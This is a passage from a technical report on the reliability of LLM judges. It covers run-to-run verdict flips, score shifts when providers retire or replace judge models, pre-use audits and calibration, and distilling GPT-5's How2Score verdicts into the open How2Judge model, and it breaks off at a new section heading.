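Judging 200 procedures five times each takes 1,000 verdicts and reduces the total error only from 3.5 to 3.4 points. Judging 1,000 different procedures once each takes the same number of verdicts and would reduce it to 1.6 points. To estimate how well a model writes procedures in general, it is much better to spend money on more procedures than on more runs.

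Ayyagari's results support this. On Arena-Hard, the data could not reliably separate the models in six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking. Removing the judge's randomness did not change that number.

The formula assumes that flips on different items are independent. If one run used different hardware that made the judge stricter throughout, scores would vary more than the formula predicts. One of Ayyagari's results allows a rough check. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave two Llama models win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. With 805 prompts and a flip rate of 5.29%, the formula predicts that the two models will swap places in about 36% of runs, and they did so in 4 of 10.

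### When to run the judge again

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same items than for scoring one model. Both models get the same easy and difficult goals, so much of the variation from the choice of items cancels out, but the judge's randomness doesn't. Suppose two checkpoints have similar scores but receive different verdicts on 15% of the How2Bench goals. With a flip rate of 5%, the judge's randomness accounts for a third of the variance in the difference between their scores, compared with a tenth of the variance in a single model's score.

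Wang found that in comparisons of this kind, results usually varied more between runs than with the choice of questions. Most of the variation between runs came from the tested models, which wrote a new answer each time. Judging one stored procedure five times does not reduce that variation, so a researcher comparing two models would learn more by having each model write several procedures per goal and judging each procedure once.

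When someone scores the same stored procedures twice, for example to find out whether a judge has changed, the choice of items doesn't affect the comparison. If the judge has not changed, the scores should differ only because of its randomness, which has a standard deviation of 0.27 points for 7,000 procedures and 1.6 points for 200. A difference of more than about half a point on the full benchmark would therefore suggest a real change, but a 2-point change in a judge's agreement with the 200 human labels could easily be chance.

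Repeated runs matter most for individual verdicts, such as whether one recipe works or what label to give a training example. Chang and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 twice to filter the labels for How2Judge. If a judge passes a procedure 70% of the time, the majority of five runs will pass it 84% of the time. Yagubyan's judges, which ran at temperature 1, needed 11 runs on average for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs.

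The same applies to scores for individual answers. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each at its default settings. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means repeated scores are identical, was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five.

### What to report

Ayyagari recommends that anyone who publishes a leaderboard run the judge at least five times and report the flip rate with a confidence interval. They should also publish the settings, the reasoning allowance and the verdicts from every run, so that others can calculate the uncertainty. They should turn off caching, since stored answers would make the judge look more consistent than it is. They should also use a second judge from another company.

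For How2Bench, five runs with GPT-5 would cost about $75 per model instead of $15. That is affordable for a final comparison, but it adds up for a team that scores hundreds of checkpoints. A cheaper option is to run the judge twice on 500 random procedures. If the true flip rate is 5%, this would estimate it to within about 2 percentage points, which is accurate enough for the formula. The second run would cost about $1.

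Five runs are too few to establish that a single verdict is stable. If a judge fails a procedure in all five runs, Ayyagari estimates that the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a pass on the next run still extends from 0 to about 45%. The estimated flip rate for the whole benchmark is far more precise because it combines thousands of items.

People who run an open-weight judge on their own hardware can avoid most of the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting that makes the serving program SGLang use the same order of addition for every batch size. The setting also accepts a seed for each request, so the output is repeatable even at temperatures above 0. It slows SGLang by about 34% on average.

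Requiring repeatable output can slow a server more when many users share it. Gond and colleagues found that one request for repeatable output in a batch of 11 cut the server's speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because all 11 requests had to use the slower routines. Their system generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in a fixed order only for users who need repeatable output. More than half of the requests passed this check without rewriting. Providers could offer something similar, but users of a hosted judge cannot install it themselves.

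Neither repeatable output nor averaging makes a judge more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges were much more consistent from run to run than they were accurate, and averaging reduced the random variation in their scores but left the bias. If a judge wrongly treats a short soaking time for lentils as a critical failure, it may well fail the recipe in all five runs.

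## What happens to scores when the provider replaces the judge

A judge's verdicts can vary between runs of the same model, but scores can change much more when a different model replaces it. This can happen because the provider points an alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, to a newer model, because the user chooses to upgrade, or because the provider withdraws the old model and users have to switch.

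A redirected alias is the hardest change to notice, because the user's code keeps working. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, recorded that in July 2026 the alias deepseek-chat led to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April, and gemini-flash-latest led to Gemini 3.5 Flash, generally available since May. Neither alias switched models during the study, but a researcher who used the same names in March would probably have reached older models.

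A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 prevents the provider from redirecting requests to a different model, but the provider can still withdraw the dated model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only about two weeks for previews. The recommended replacement may also be short-lived. When OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which it shut down in July.

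### Judges that are closing

OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5, the teacher model for How2Judge, from its standard API on 11 December 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed only the dated versions of the GPT-5 models, and a developer asked in the forum thread *Clarification needed* whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated version was removed. By 18 November, the page also listed the aliases, including gpt-5, with the same removal date.

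OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 also changed. It was GPT-5.5 in a table quoted in the forum thread, GPT-5.6 Sol in August and GPT-6.1 Sol in November. Research groups that followed the recommendation at different times could have ended up with different judges.

Some customers may be able to keep a closed model by paying OpenAI for dedicated capacity. Microsoft, which also sells access to GPT-5, may keep it a little longer. An AI-generated answer on Microsoft's support site, in the thread *clarification on oai model expiration date* (2026), gives a retirement date of 5 February 2027. Most researchers, though, will soon be unable to get new How2Score verdicts from GPT-5. They will have had about two months to use it as the reference judge for StepBench, which appeared in October 2026.

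Older benchmarks are in the same position. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original default judges of several benchmarks. The table shows these judges alongside OpenAI's shutdown dates.

| Benchmark | Original default judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March or 23 October 2026 (OpenAI lists both) |
| MT-Bench | gpt-4 | 23 October 2026 |
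| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |

From mid-January, nobody will be able to run any of these benchmarks with its original default judge through the standard API.

### Essay scores before and after an upgrade

A withdrawal can also interrupt a study. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 and were due to score a set of English essays next. Between the two rounds, the provider closed one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, to accounts like the researcher's. The researcher noticed within hours because each judge rescored a fixed set of 12 essays at intervals, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. The study has Portuguese scores from Sonnet 4 but no English ones.

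The Portuguese essays also show how five upgrades affected the scores. The table measures agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which gives more weight to large disagreements.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
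| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Unclear |

All five upgrades changed how strict the judge was, and four also clearly changed its agreement with people. None fitted the "silent drift" that the researcher had predicted before collecting the data, in which an upgrade makes a judge stricter or more lenient while its agreement with people stays practically the same.

If a school switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its average score would drop by 133 points even if the students wrote as well as before. That is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

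### Three ways a judge can change

All the judges in the essay study ran on Amazon's hosted platform, so differences in the serving software could have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by testing open-weight models with fixed weights. They describe version v of a judge with the formula

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here x is the item, and z(x) lists the judge's assessments of it on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and the offset b_v makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall. The increasing function g_v turns the total into the reported score.

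Each part can change when a new version arrives, and each change needs a different repair.

| What changes | Effect on scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The offset b | The scale moves, but the items stay in the same order | Calibrate: use items scored by both versions to convert old scores to the new scale |
| The weights w | Some items change places | Score everything again with the new judge, or keep the old one |
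| The slope of g | The judge stops discriminating and gives most items nearly the same score | Do not use the new judge in this set-up |

Suppose one recipe gets 8 for completeness and 4 for clarity, and another gets 5 and 8. If both criteria count equally, the second recipe wins by 6.5 to 6. If a new version of the judge gives completeness 80% of the weight, the first wins by 7.2 to 5.6. This reversal can't be predicted from the old totals, because they don't show how each recipe did on each criterion.

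Researchers cannot observe z(x) directly. The scores can therefore show what type of change has occurred, but not which criterion gained or lost weight.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. Some of the proposals had flaws that human reviewers had identified. The prompts and settings stayed the same. In the table, Kendall's tau measures how closely two versions agree on the ranking of the proposals. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

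| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Kendall's tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Main change | Scale | Order | Discrimination |

For Qwen, the shift was almost the same, 0.31 standard deviations, on a separate set of 48 test proposals. Calibration on a random sample of 40 or more proposals typically removed at least three quarters of the average difference. However, even a conversion fitted to all the available scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Qwen's ranking also changed slightly more than reruns of either version would explain, so the three types of change can overlap.

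Average scores changed little between versions of Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 standard deviations more lenient on those they had rated highest. It also tracked the reviewers' soundness scores better than any of the other five judges. A new judge can therefore be more accurate than the old one and still make comparisons with old scores invalid.

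Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a user who read a few of them could easily have thought the judge was working. When it only had to list defects, it distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor did. The fault was in the last step, where the model turns its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code.

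The 59% figure overstates the effect of this upgrade on selection, because Mistral 3.1 was already unreliable: 38% of its top 30% changed between two runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang attribute only about 14 percentage points of turnover to the new version. Once most proposals have the same score, the top 30% also depends heavily on how the software breaks ties.

They also tested whether the versions differed because one had more subject knowledge. Giving both the same factual notes on each proposal barely reduced the gap. But the notes left out most of the flaws reviewers had found, so notes showing more expertise might have reduced it further.

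These models had fixed weights, so unseen changes by a provider cannot explain the results. Replacing an open or hosted model is enough to shift the scores, but users of open weights can decline the replacement. Anyone who downloaded Mistral 3.1 can keep using it, while GPT-5 will not be available through OpenAI's standard API after 11 December.

### When papers go from accept to reject

How2Score gives a pass or a fail, so the closest comparison is a judge whose scores lead to a decision. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 before it announced its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as leaning towards acceptance.

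On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share accepted fell from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, released seven months later. On 60 papers, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison.

Rerunning the same version on a smaller sample of 24 papers moved between 0 and 5 of them. Five is not negligible in a sample that size, but changing the version moved many more papers in the same sample, 15 of 22 for Opus and 17 of 24 for Gemini. The five papers that moved between runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash went in both directions, two up and three down, so its accept share hardly changed.

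Even when Guo specified in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The versions ranked papers more similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentile rankings of another 57 papers, although their acceptance rates on those papers differed by 44 percentage points. Repeat runs of the same Opus version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94.

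To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate all the critiques. Across 79 papers, the accept share had fallen by 51 points, which Guo divides as follows:

- Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered the share by 35 points, averaged over the two versions as raters.
- The later version was slightly more generous when it rated the same critique, which raised the share by 14 points on average.
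- The remaining drop of 30 points came from differences between the rating each version gave in its full review and the one it gave when it saw only its own critique.

Opus 5.5 also listed more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, counted after another model had rewritten the critiques in a neutral style. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses for 30 papers and found support in the text for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

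This could matter even more for How2Score, because a single critical failure fails a procedure. A new judge that notices more real flaws could sharply lower the pass rate, and readers might conclude that models had become worse at writing instructions.

It is not yet clear which Opus version is the better reviewer. In Guo's smaller samples, about 30% of human reviews leaned towards acceptance, which is between the rates for the two versions. The conference plans to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has preregistered tests against those decisions.

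Researchers cannot correct for a new judge by assuming that newer models are stricter. Opus 5.5 was stricter than Opus 4.6, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and the newer essay judges were stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

### Checking a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. Both versions score a fixed set of items from the same field, including some that are known to be sound and some that are known to be flawed. The user then asks three questions in order:

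1. Does the new judge give more than half of the items the same score, or barely separate sound items from flawed ones? If so, do not use it.
2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a rerun? If so, score everything again or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of the items cross the pass mark? If so, calibrate.

GPT-5 costs about $15 for 7,000 How2Score verdicts, so 200 calls would cost less than 50 cents. The main expense would be finding procedures that people have reliably checked.

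The researchers settled on these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the thresholds need testing on new models. They applied two of them, for separation and for crossing the pass mark, to OpenAI's change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the 48 test proposals, the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter and 12.5% of decisions changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of decisions changed. The audit had detected the problem but badly underestimated it. After calibration, 19% of decisions still changed.

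The ranking question might have led to a different recommendation. Kendall's tau on the test proposals was 0.85 between the two judge versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between reruns of each version. Under the audit's rule, this result requires scoring everything again.

The audit would also need changes for How2Score. With only two possible verdicts, at least half of the items always receive the same one, so finding that half share a verdict does not signal a problem. A better test is whether the judge passes procedures known to be sound and fails those known to be flawed.

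Calibration is also weaker with pass-or-fail verdicts, because they do not show which procedures only just passed. A researcher can still estimate the new overall pass rate. Suppose the old judge passed 60% of procedures, and a sample shows that the new one passes 85% of those and 5% of the rest. The new pass rate should be about 53% (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05). This estimate does not show which verdicts would change, and the percentages may differ between writing models.

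Even with graded scores, calibration leaves many individual errors. In the essay study, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Calibration with 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

### Probe items and records

An audit helps when the user knows about an upgrade. To detect a redirected alias, the user can send the judge the same probe items at regular intervals. The essay researcher calculated that 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, the 19-point drop for Opus, would take about 100.

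A judge that gives procedures pass-or-fail verdicts needs more probes than one that gives scores out of 1,000, because each verdict carries less information. If 5% of verdicts flip between runs, the difference between two pass rates on 20 procedures has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from chance alone, so a real shift of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. About 200 procedures would be safer. Probes cannot restore a judge that the provider has replaced, and they miss any change that affects only topics outside the probe set.

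Good records help others find out why two scores differ. JudgeArena, a program that runs several benchmarks with a choice of judges, saves the exact command, settings, start and end times, and software versions with every result. It also stores a hash of the judge's prompt and of the selection of test items. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if someone changes even one word of the prompt.

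These records cannot fully identify a hosted judge. In the example Lushtaku and colleagues print, the judge appears under the name given in the command. If that name were an alias, it would not show which model answered. They acknowledge that hosted models can change and that their records cannot prevent this.

Chehbouni and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's version and the date they used it, which would help readers work out which model an alias referred to. For an evaluation that continues over time, they also ask its makers to say how they plan to maintain or retire it. A benchmark that relies on GPT-5 should have had such a plan by June 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down.

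### What stored verdicts can do

The best protection for published results is to save every response in full. Ballı stored about 17,800 model calls, so anyone with the log and scripts can recalculate every number in the paper without contacting a provider, even after all the models have been withdrawn.

Keeping the full responses, not just the verdicts, also helps reveal mistakes. In Ballı's early results, one judge did 32 percentage points worse in Turkish than in English, and repeating the experiment with ten times as many items seemed to confirm this. But a wrongly set length limit had cut many of the Turkish answers down to a few words, which Ballı discovered only by reading them.

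Anyone who saves GPT-5's verdicts on a varied set of procedures before 11 December can later check its replacement by giving it the same procedures and measuring how much the verdicts differ. Without those saved verdicts, a direct comparison will be impossible once GPT-5 is gone.

However, a log only contains answers to prompts that someone has already sent, so it will have no verdicts on the new procedures that a model released next year will write. Reusing the verdict on the most similar old procedure would be unreliable, because one missing step can decide the result, as the 30-day wait did in the apartment sale. To judge new procedures roughly as GPT-5 would have, researchers need a model trained on its verdicts.

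## How a large judge is distilled into a small open model

Chang and colleagues had a precedent for distilling a large judge into a small one. JudgeLM, a family of open judges from 2023, was trained on GPT-4's judgments.

The How2Judge recipe has five steps:

1. Fourteen models wrote procedures. Nine were versions of Olmo 2 with 1, 7 or 32 billion parameters. Six of those nine were checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model only learns to predict text. The other five models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B.
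2. GPT-5 judged every procedure twice with the How2Score prompt.
3. The researchers kept a procedure only if it received the same label, has_failure or no_failure, both times.
4. They removed any overlap with the 200 procedures that people had labelled. Otherwise the student could have done well on that test by remembering GPT-5's verdicts.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on the remaining verdicts for three epochs, or passes through the data. The batch size was 64, so the model's weights changed once for every 64 examples. The learning rate, which scales each change, was 0.000005.

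The researchers collected 72,920 GPT-5 annotations, but it is unclear whether this number includes the inconsistent ones they discarded. If the student trained on all 72,920, training updated its weights about 3,400 times (72,920 × 3 / 64).

### What the student learns to predict

In this kind of fine-tuning, the student receives a prompt x and the teacher's response y, and the training software adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. It minimises

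L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t in the response, p is the probability that the student gives to that token, and the sum runs over the whole response. For How2Score, x is the judge prompt and y is GPT-5's reasoning and list of critical failures. Chang and colleagues do not specify how much of that response the student had to reproduce. But How2Judge describes the failures it finds, as it did for the refused PCR task, so its training almost certainly included more than the two labels.

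The formula weights every token equally, although very few tokens decide the verdict. In the How2Score format, a procedure passes if the model closes the list of failures right after opening it, and fails if the model starts an entry. In a response of 300 tokens, that choice is one of 300 terms. A student can therefore reduce L a good deal by imitating GPT-5's phrasing, without getting better at telling sound procedures from faulty ones.

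Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, tried to correct this imbalance when they distilled GPT-4 into Themis, a judge of chatbot answers with 14 billion parameters. They kept the usual formula for scores and formatting, but for the explanations they required only that the student's words be close in meaning to GPT-4's. The average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.684 to 0.673 on one test set and from 0.676 to 0.652 on the other. These gains are small, so How2Judge probably loses little accuracy by using the usual formula throughout.

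In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues add a second stage of training after ordinary fine-tuning. This stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The judge can then learn from the contrast between a right and a wrong verdict, whereas the How2Judge recipe only gives it verdicts to copy.

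### Why both weak and strong models wrote the procedures

The 14 writers vary widely in ability. The table shows the How2Bench scores that How2Judge gave most of them. The published results omit two of the pretraining checkpoints, so the table uses scores from neighbouring checkpoints instead.

| Writer | Procedures that pass |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B, two pretraining checkpoints | 1–2% |
| Olmo 2 1B Instruct | 6% |
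| Olmo 2 7B, two pretraining checkpoints | 8–10% |
| Olmo 2 32B, two pretraining checkpoints | 15–18% |
| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | 27% |
| Olmo 2 32B Instruct | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 68% |

The student's training data includes procedures from both small and strong models. If only the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints had written procedures, the student could have matched almost every label by failing everything. Strong models provide most of the passes, along with failures that are hard to spot, such as Gemini's fluent apartment procedure that omits the waiting period. Small models provide examples of garbled and repetitive text, which the student needs because researchers also use How2Judge to score early checkpoints.

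Mixing the two creates a different problem, because the student may learn to recognise which model wrote a procedure instead of checking its steps. Weak models are easy to recognise by their mistakes. At the end of pretraining, Olmo 2 1B repeated a step word for word in 5.6% of its procedures and wrote the wrong number of steps in 12%. For Olmo 2 32B Instruct, both figures were 0.1% or less.

A student using this shortcut could pass everything from Gemini and GPT-5 and fail everything else. If the 11 writers in the table contributed equally, it would match about 81% of the labels without evaluating any steps. High agreement on a mixture like this is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Measuring the student's agreement with GPT-5 separately for each writer would be a better check.

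The mixture also affects the balance of labels, and failures probably outnumbered passes by at least two to one in the training data. The average pass rate in the table is about 23%, counting each checkpoint separately. Even if the other three writers passed 60% of the time, the average for all 14 would be only about 31%.

An imbalance like this can make a student overuse the common label. In an early version of Themis, about 56% of GPT-4's scores were 4 out of 5, and the student gave far too many 4s. When Hu and colleagues removed some of the examples scored 4, the student's average error on one test set fell from 1.068 to 0.908. The judge in *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grades how well a job or a person matches a LinkedIn search query, from 0 to 4. To avoid the same problem, the team added examples of the rarer grades until the five were roughly even.

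Chang and colleagues do not mention rebalancing their labels. Any imbalance may not have mattered much, because How2Judge gave higher scores than GPT-5 did to the three models with scores from both judges. A surplus of failures in the training data should have lowered How2Judge's scores.

### What the consistency filter removes

The filter in step 3 uses a second run because a single verdict does not show how close GPT-5's decision was. If GPT-5 passes a procedure with probability p, the two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The filter keeps only the procedures on which the runs agree. Among those with the same p, a share p² / [p² + (1 − p)²] have the label no_failure.

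| Chance that GPT-5 passes the procedure | Chance that the procedure stays in the data | Chance of a pass label if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 99% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The filter works well when GPT-5 usually gives a procedure the same verdict. If it does so on 90% of runs, for example, a single run would produce the less common label 10% of the time, and the filter reduces this to about 1%. When GPT-5 is equally likely to give either verdict, the filter discards half of the procedures, but the labels on the other half are still random.

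Borderline procedures are therefore rarer in the training data than among the procedures the student will later judge. The student gets less practice on the cases that are hardest to judge, such as a cooking instruction that is vague but perhaps still usable. Researchers could instead run GPT-5 five times on each procedure and train the student on the share of passes. This would teach the student which cases are close, but the labels would cost two and a half times as much.

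Chang and colleagues do not publish the share of procedures that the filter discards, which is also GPT-5's flip rate. With roughly 73,000 procedures, this estimate would be very precise and better to use in calculations than an assumed 5%.

If GPT-5 makes the same mistake in both runs, the filter keeps it and the student learns it. The filter also compares only the labels, so a procedure stays in the data even if GPT-5 failed it for different reasons in each run.

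### The StepBench student

Rahmani and colleagues used nearly the same method for StepBench but describe no consistency filter. They collected 82,000 GPT-5 judgments on plans from a range of models and fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on them for three epochs to produce a judge called StepEval. With a batch size of 16, training updated the model's weights about 15,000 times, over four times as many as for How2Judge. The learning rate was 0.00001, twice that of How2Judge.

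They also generated the training prompts with the same code that the judge uses when it scores plans, because differences in layout that wouldn't affect a larger model may hurt a small model's performance.

StepEval agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the 200 plans that people had labelled for StepBench, and How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of the 200 procedures in its own test set. The difference could easily be due to chance and the test sets differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether the filter helps. Researchers could test this by training two student models on the same procedures, one with the filter and one without.

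### What the labels cost

At $15 for 7,000 procedures, each GPT-5 verdict costs about a fifth of a cent. Two passes over 72,920 procedures (145,840 verdicts) would cost about $310, or about as much as 21 runs of the full benchmark. This estimate is probably low. If 72,920 is the number left after the filter and GPT-5's flip rate is 5%, the researchers would have paid about $330 for nearly 77,000 pairs of verdicts. Neither figure includes the computing time to train and run the student.

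By this estimate, a research group scoring fewer than about 20 models would spend less by using GPT-5 directly. Chang and colleagues published scores for 50 Olmo checkpoints, which would have cost about $750 with GPT-5, and also used How2Judge to supply rewards during training. Anyone who downloads How2Judge avoids the labelling cost, but most groups can afford GPT-5's $15 per model.

Reproducibility is the stronger reason to distil in this case. Unlike GPT-5, How2Judge will remain available after 11 December, and users can make its output repeatable. Most researchers could not get either benefit from a hosted judge, even by paying more.

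Cost was decisive at LinkedIn, where Le and colleagues wanted more than 10 million grades a day. At GPT-5's price for How2Score verdicts, that would cost about $21,000 a day. They used OpenAI's o3 as the teacher and distilled it into a student with 8 billion parameters, the same size as How2Judge. A grade from o3 costs 92 times as much as one from the student, and a human grade would cost at least 154 times as much as the student's, even at the lowest rates on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. If the ratio of 92 also held for How2Judge, a benchmark run would cost about 16 cents instead of $15, but the prompts and hardware may be quite different.

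How2Judge might also have needed fewer labels. When Hu and colleagues trained Themis on randomly chosen examples, more data did not reliably improve it. A carefully chosen mixture of 800 examples scored 0.396 overall, almost as high as the 0.401 from the full set of about 14,000, on a scale where 0 is random guessing. The best score, 0.410, came from 3,200 examples, after the researchers had removed those in which GPT-4's response seemed to have unusually little to do with the prompt. They found these mixtures by comparing many on their own test sets, so the best one's small advantage may be partly luck.

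These results concern chatbot answers in ten very different categories, such as translation and programming, so they do not show how many examples How2Judge needed. Training it on 5,000, 20,000 and 70,000 labels would answer that question. If 5,000 were enough, two passes with GPT-5 would cost about $21.

### Verdicts with or without reasons

A student model can learn to give reasons with its verdict or the verdict alone. Reasons let a user check why a recipe failed, but generating them makes the judge slower.

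A How2Score judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict. Themis follows more elaborate instructions to identify which of the listed criteria matter for the answer, add any that are missing, score each one and combine the scores. But it writes the overall score before the strengths and shortcomings, so these written reasons can't change the score, although they may have helped the student learn during training.

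LinkedIn's live search has to handle more than 10,000 queries per second, far too many for an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasons. Le and colleagues therefore distilled this judge, itself the student of another model, into a smaller one. They removed about 40% of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained what was left with the help of written reasons, but it outputs only a single token. The weighted kappa between this model and the 8-billion-parameter student was 0.767. Its agreement with people could be lower, because this kappa measures how well it copies the student, which itself differs from the teacher.

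Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use language models to judge answers without generating any text. When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers suspected that a small model's hidden states might indicate that an answer is bad even when the model is poor at writing a judgment of it.

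They had Llama 3 8B answer mathematics and science questions, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, score the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then read the same judging prompts. The researchers collected the hidden states from each layer, compressed them and trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek's scores. In its simplest form, such a classifier calculates

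p(good) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w · h + b)])

where h is the compressed hidden state, and w and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. The language model itself does not change. The researchers counted a score of 4 or 5 as good, and they also trained classifiers to predict the exact score.

This usually took fewer than 100 examples per score. The classifiers did much better than the same small models asked to write a score, and in many cases they came close to DeepSeek's judgments.

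A classifier like this could make How2Score very fast, since the model would only have to read the procedure. But it would give no list of failures, so a user could not tell whether its judgment was based on a missing step or clumsy wording. The experiments also used answers to mathematics and science questions rather than everyday procedures.

### One teacher or several

How2Judge, StepEval, Themis and LinkedIn's student each learned from a single teacher at a time, so each could inherit that teacher's mistakes. Taking the majority verdict of several teachers would remove some of these mistakes. If three judges each matched the human majority 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority verdict would match it about 90% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because judges that follow the same prompt and reference tend to make the same mistakes.

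Training the student on scores from three models might make it more accurate, but would also put its scores on a new scale. For someone who wants to keep new scores comparable with earlier ones from GPT-5, GPT-5 alone is the better teacher, even if the student is somewhat less accurate.

### Where human labels come in

Chang and colleagues used their 200 human labels only to test the judges. Having people label all the training data was not realistic, because 72,920 procedures at $18 each would cost about $1.3 million.

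LinkedIn used human labels earlier in the process, to correct the teacher model before distilling it into the student. Product experts graded a few hundred search results under a written policy, and o3 graded the same results. When the grades differed, the experts checked whether o3 was wrong, a person was wrong or the policy had a gap.

The weighted kappa between o3 and the experts was initially 0.67. It rose to 0.71 after the experts corrected labels where o3's output pointed to something they had missed, and to 0.77 after three more rounds, which mostly clarified the policy. Agreement among the experts was 0.83. These are weighted kappas on a five-point scale, so they are not comparable with the 0.66 for GPT-5's pass-or-fail verdicts.

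Part of this increase was almost guaranteed. If experts recheck only the labels that the judge disputes, their corrections can raise agreement but not lower it. Labels that the judge and the experts both got wrong stay unchanged. A new set of labels would measure the improvement more fairly.

Correcting the teacher is still worthwhile, because the student learns from everything the teacher labels afterwards. Le and colleagues required the student to reach a kappa of at least 0.7 with the experts, and it reached 0.72 for job searches and 0.73 for people searches. An early version reached only 0.54 for people searches. The gain came from a better teacher, more examples of the rarer grades, and fine-tuning all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

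The same approach could have improved How2Judge. GPT-5 disagreed with the human majority on 34 of the 200 procedures, and examining those disagreements might have exposed faulty rules in the prompt before GPT-5 applied them to 73,000 procedures. But labels used to correct GPT-5 no longer provide an independent test of it, so Chang and colleagues would have needed a second set, costing another $3,600.

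Human labels could replace the teacher if the student only reads hidden states. The 200 How2Everything labels include about 100 passes and 100 failures, close to the amount of data Li and colleagues used for each score. But training on all 200 would leave none for testing.

### A fixed rubric

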